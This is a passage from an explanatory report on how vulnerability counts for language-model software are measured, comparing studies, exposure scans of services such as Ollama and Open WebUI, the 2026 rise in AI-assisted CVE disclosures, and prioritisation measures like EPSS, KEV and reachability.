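### How the sample changes the leading flaw

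Wang and colleagues started from published reports and studied software for large language models instead of general frameworks. They chose GitHub projects with more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks), over 30 issues and an update within the past year. They then collected 4,157 records from the CVE list, GitHub, huntr and four security companies. After removing duplicates, unrelated records and anything from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they read the remaining 597 vulnerabilities and kept 529, in 77 projects.

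| Class | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 121 | 23% |
| Injection | 91 | 17% |
| Faulty access control | 76 | 14% |
| Mishandled model files, templates and datasets | 54 | 10% |
| Outside control of addresses and similar references | 43 | 8% |
| Calculation errors, memory errors and unhandled conditions | 32 | 6% |
| Unchecked model output | 24 | 5% |
| Resource exhaustion | 23 | 4% |
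| Faults in platforms for managing language models | 16 | 3% |
| Faults in distributed training | 4 | 1% |
| Other | 45 | 9% |

The size of path traversal's lead depends partly on how the researchers defined the classes. The "unchecked model output" class includes 19 cases in which the output became code, a database query or a script in a web page, and the class for mishandled files includes seven template injections. Counting these 26 cases as injection would raise that class to 117. Adding the three cases that involve model files to path traversal would raise it to 124, so its lead would shrink from 30 vulnerabilities to seven.

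Lai and colleagues' results look quite different. The largest group they give a number for is poor control of resources such as memory and tensors, with 950 cases (31%). In Shifat and colleagues' sample of GitHub advisories, code injection was most common.

These results are compatible. TensorFlow supplied 71% of Lai and colleagues' cases, and most of its code is compiled, so memory errors were bound to be common. Wang and colleagues' sample consists mainly of web software. Chat interfaces and other applications account for 210 of its 529 vulnerabilities, and tools for logging and managing models account for another 124. The samples also barely overlap in time, since one ends in January 2023 and the other begins a few weeks earlier. A security team that read only one of these studies might prioritize the wrong kind of check.

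Some of the 348 vulnerabilities that came from huntr would have been recorded without it. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates from the other collections but not from huntr's, so a flaw listed in both huntr and CVE counts as huntr's. Even so, bounty hunters reported about two thirds of the sample.

Bounty hunters' preferences may explain some of the differences between types of software. The sample averages 11.3 vulnerabilities per project for logging and management tools, but only 2.3 for model servers. Management tools may be less secure, or their flaws may be easier to find. A bounty hunter might find an ordinary web flaw in an afternoon, while a flaw in a server's GPU code would take special equipment and much more time.

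Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, used a much wider sample. They searched PyPI and npm for packages related to language models and kept 13,486. Only 180 known vulnerabilities clearly affected these packages, and 148 of them (82%) came from huntr. Like Wang and colleagues, they kept huntr's copy when there were duplicates, in their case because huntr's reports explain the flaw and its fix in detail.

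Probably nobody has ever searched most of the 13,486 packages for flaws, so the count of only 180 vulnerabilities doesn't show that the software is safe. Hu and colleagues wanted to trace which other packages a flaw could affect, so they don't break the vulnerabilities down by type, and we can't tell from their study whether path traversal or injection is more common.

### What the scan of exposed services measured

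Wang and colleagues also estimated how many running services had known flaws. They chose 233 remotely exploitable vulnerabilities, which affected 21 of the 77 projects. To find services that used these projects, they searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, for distinctive features such as page titles and icons.

FOFA listed 353,211 matching services, but only 63,243 (18%) responded when the researchers contacted them. They then determined each responding service's version, usually from a web address that reports it, and compared it with the affected version ranges in the advisories. They found a match for 28,870 services, or 45.6% of those that responded.

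| Software | Responding services | Services with a matching version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dify (builds AI applications) | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |
| Open WebUI (chat interface) | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
| Ollama (runs language models) | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |
| Gradio (creates web demonstrations) | 5,150 | 454 | 9% |
| RAGFlow (answers questions from documents) | 1,535 | 1,288 | 84% |
| TensorBoard (displays training results) | 317 | 0 | 0% |

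The scan covered only projects that already had remotely exploitable flaws, so 45.6% is not an estimate for AI services in general. The method also works best for applications with their own web page. An outsider usually can't tell which version of PyTorch a service uses, so such a scan will miss most flaws in the libraries that services are built on.

A version match means that a service reports a version with a published flaw, not that anyone has broken in. The flawed feature may be switched off, or an attacker may need an account. The operator may have put a login in front of the service or installed a fix that didn't change the version number. Some services may be decoys. Wang and colleagues compared versions and did not test whether attacks would work. They acknowledge that the method can produce false alarms and misses.

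They also counted 133,411 pairs of one service and one vulnerability affecting it, or about 4.6 per vulnerable service. In 71% of the pairs, the vulnerability had a high or critical severity score. The share of distinct vulnerabilities with such scores could be different, because each one is counted once for every service it affects. A serious vulnerability in Open WebUI could add up to 12,097 pairs, while an equally serious one in a rarely used program might add five.

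Wang and colleagues also report that 35.5% of the pairs could let an attacker read or alter model files, but that percentage covers only the 81,294 pairs they linked to important parts of a language-model service. The 28,862 pairs it counts are 22% of all the pairs. Both percentages describe what an attacker might do, since the researchers had no data on what attackers actually did.

### The surge of 2026

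The share of flaws that people find changed sharply in 2026. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE records by the afternoon of 13 November. The next morning, the statistics site CVE.ICU had 97,664, or about 308 a day, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, or about 132 a day.

Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures grew from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. In September, CISA cited a projection of 96,000 new CVE records for the year. CVE.ICU's count had passed that number by mid-November.

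Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searches are driving "a majority of what we're seeing". This is an informed estimate, because CVE records have no standard label for flaws found with AI. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck credited only 442 of the year's records, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, whose Glasswing programme uses AI to find flaws in important software. If Bressers is right, most of the increase came from many other researchers and companies using similar tools.

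The research group Epoch AI (2026) examined a narrower set of records, covering high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 notable organisations. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. The monthly count of these flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. In June it reached about 1,550, more than three times the highest monthly figure before the announcement.

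The timing fits an effect of AI, but it doesn't prove that Mythos caused the whole increase. Developers often need weeks or months to fix a flaw before they publish it, so people must have found many of April's flaws before the announcement. Some of those people may have used earlier models, and Anthropic may have used Mythos internally before announcing it.

Following the same organisations over time is sensible because the full CVE list also grows when new organisations start publishing. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* gives the example of Linux, which added thousands of records after it became a CNA in 2024, though it had not suddenly become less secure that year. A fixed group is still imperfect because an organisation in it can change its own policy.

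Counts for recent months also tend to rise over time. The summary in *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), which Epoch AI published on 2 July, gives about 1,300 severe flaws for June instead of 1,550. The higher number probably includes records that arrived later.

A few companies can also have a large effect on the count. Greig names Oracle and the router maker Totolink among the vendors responsible for many of the year's disclosures. Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July update, according to Carrier Management (2026). If each had received a new CVE record that month, they would have made up about a seventh of July's total.

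### Comparing one year with another

In the earlier formula, AI-assisted search raises *s*, the share of flaws that people find. The number of advisories can therefore double while the code stays the same or even improves. Many of the flaws published in 2026 had probably been in the software for years, so a yearly total mixes new mistakes with old ones that became easier to find.

A better comparison would group flaws by the year a developer introduced them. Recent years would look too good, because people have had less time to search the newer code. Researchers could also search an old and a new version of a library with the same tool and budget. If the tool is a language model, they would have to account for what it may have learned about the old version's flaws from published advisories during training.

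The exploitation figures help to show what has changed beyond the amount of searching. Google Threat Intelligence Group, whose report *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) is the source of Greig's figures, recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two thirds, from about 10.6 to 17.6. Observed attacks did increase, but by less than disclosures.

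Much of the increase in attacks involved flaws that were already public. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that zero-days, which attackers exploit before the developers know about them, rose from an average of eight a month to 11. By subtraction, attacks on known flaws rose from roughly three a month to nearly seven. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements. If so, publishing more advisories also gives attackers more material to study, and users have less time to install each fix.

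According to Markovic, half of the AI-found flaws that Google identified allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google's researchers think this is largely because people tend to point AI tools at important systems first. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck's figure for all flaws is about 1.4%. AI-found flaws may therefore do more harm if exploited, but there is no clear sign that attackers are more likely to exploit them.

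### Figures for AI and machine-learning software

Google also counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. The monthly average therefore rose at least 3.9-fold, from under 48 in 2025 to over 187 in 2026. Disclosures for all software roughly doubled, so AI software's share of the total grew.

This doesn't show that AI software became less secure. There was more of it to search, and it attracted more attention from researchers.

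About half of the AI-related flaws disclosed in 2026 were in agent frameworks such as Langflow and Flowise. Another 212 were in software that runs or serves models, including vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM, and nearly a quarter of these involved missing logins or server-side request forgery. Wang and colleagues found only 38 flaws in model servers, inference software and gateways over more than two years.

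Other companies' totals are hard to reconcile with Google's:

| Source | What the company counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI-related software | 2025 | Fewer than 576 |
| Trend Micro | AI-related CVE records | 2025 | 2,130 |
| Kaspersky | AI and language-model services | April to June 2026 | 935 |

Trend Micro's figure, from *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, is almost four times the maximum implied by Google's count for the same year. The most likely reason is a broader definition of "AI-related", which could cover anything from a model server to an office program with a chatbot. Trend Micro's 34.6% growth rate for 2025 applies only to vulnerabilities that fit its own definition.

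Kaspersky (2026) found ten times as many flaws in the second quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025, when there must have been about 94. Critical flaws rose only about fivefold, to 119, so their share of the total fell from roughly a quarter to an eighth. Researchers may have reported many more minor flaws once searching took little effort, but a change in how people assign severity scores could have the same effect.

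### Measures that answer other questions

An operator who has to choose which flaw to fix first needs different information from someone comparing two libraries. Several other measures are available:

| Measure | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| KEV entries | Has an attacker already exploited this flaw? |
| Exploitation forecast | How likely is exploitation in the near future? |
| Time to fix | How quickly do the maintainers respond? |
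| Reachability | Can this program run the flawed code? |
| Exposure | How many installations can strangers reach? |

An entry in CISA's KEV catalogue is strong evidence that attackers have used a flaw, and usually a good reason to fix it at once. The absence of an entry is much weaker evidence that nobody has, because some attacks go unnoticed and CISA never learns of others. Experts who track exploitation disagree about its extent. Google observed attacks on 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, while VulnCheck's figure is 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 of the year's flaws by mid-November. VulnCheck probably accepts a wider range of evidence.

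The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to warn operators earlier. FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, publishes a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will try to exploit each CVE within the next 30 days, using a statistical model trained on past attacks and features of the vulnerabilities. CVSS rates a flaw's severity and doesn't predict whether anyone will exploit it.

Many flaws with low EPSS scores can together carry a high chance of attack. If a company's software has 100 known flaws, each with a score of 1%, and the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers will try to exploit at least one of them within 30 days is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That is the chance of an attempt anywhere in the world, not against that company. EPSS also relies on detected attacks, so it may work less well for a malicious model file opened on a researcher's laptop than for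 an attack on a public web server. Flaws without a CVE identifier get no EPSS score.

The measured time to fix depends on the starting date. If maintainers spend a year repairing a flaw in private and then publish the advisory and the patch together, the time from disclosure to fix is zero. Measuring from the private report would be fairer, but that date is often not public. An average time to fix also leaves out flaws that were never fixed. If developers fix nine flaws in ten days each and never fix a tenth, the average is still ten days.

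Reachability matters most for flaws in dependencies. Hu and colleagues traced CVE-2023-6730, a deserialisation flaw in the transformers library before version 4.36.0, to 1,336 other packages that depend on transformers directly or indirectly. They point out that such a flaw puts a program at risk only if the program calls the vulnerable code. Many of these packages may never call it.

An operator can use reachability analysis to postpone less urgent upgrades, but the analysis is difficult in Python. A program can choose which function to call while running, and much machine-learning code passes from Python into compiled code, where many analysis tools can't follow it. A result that shows a path to the flawed function is therefore more reliable than one that shows none.

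Exposure matters more for a server than for a library on a private machine. A critical flaw in a program that thousands of strangers can reach is more urgent than the same flaw behind a company's firewall, though an attacker already inside the network can still use it. Scans such as Wang and colleagues' help find neglected servers and warn their owners.

None of these measures shows which of two libraries contains more flaws. To find out, researchers would have to search both with the same tools and effort, and allow for differences in size. Christou and colleagues came close to this with their testing tool IvySyn. Excluding TensorFlow's deliberate aborts, they found similar crash rates in TensorFlow and PyTorch, although the two libraries' CVE counts differ greatly.
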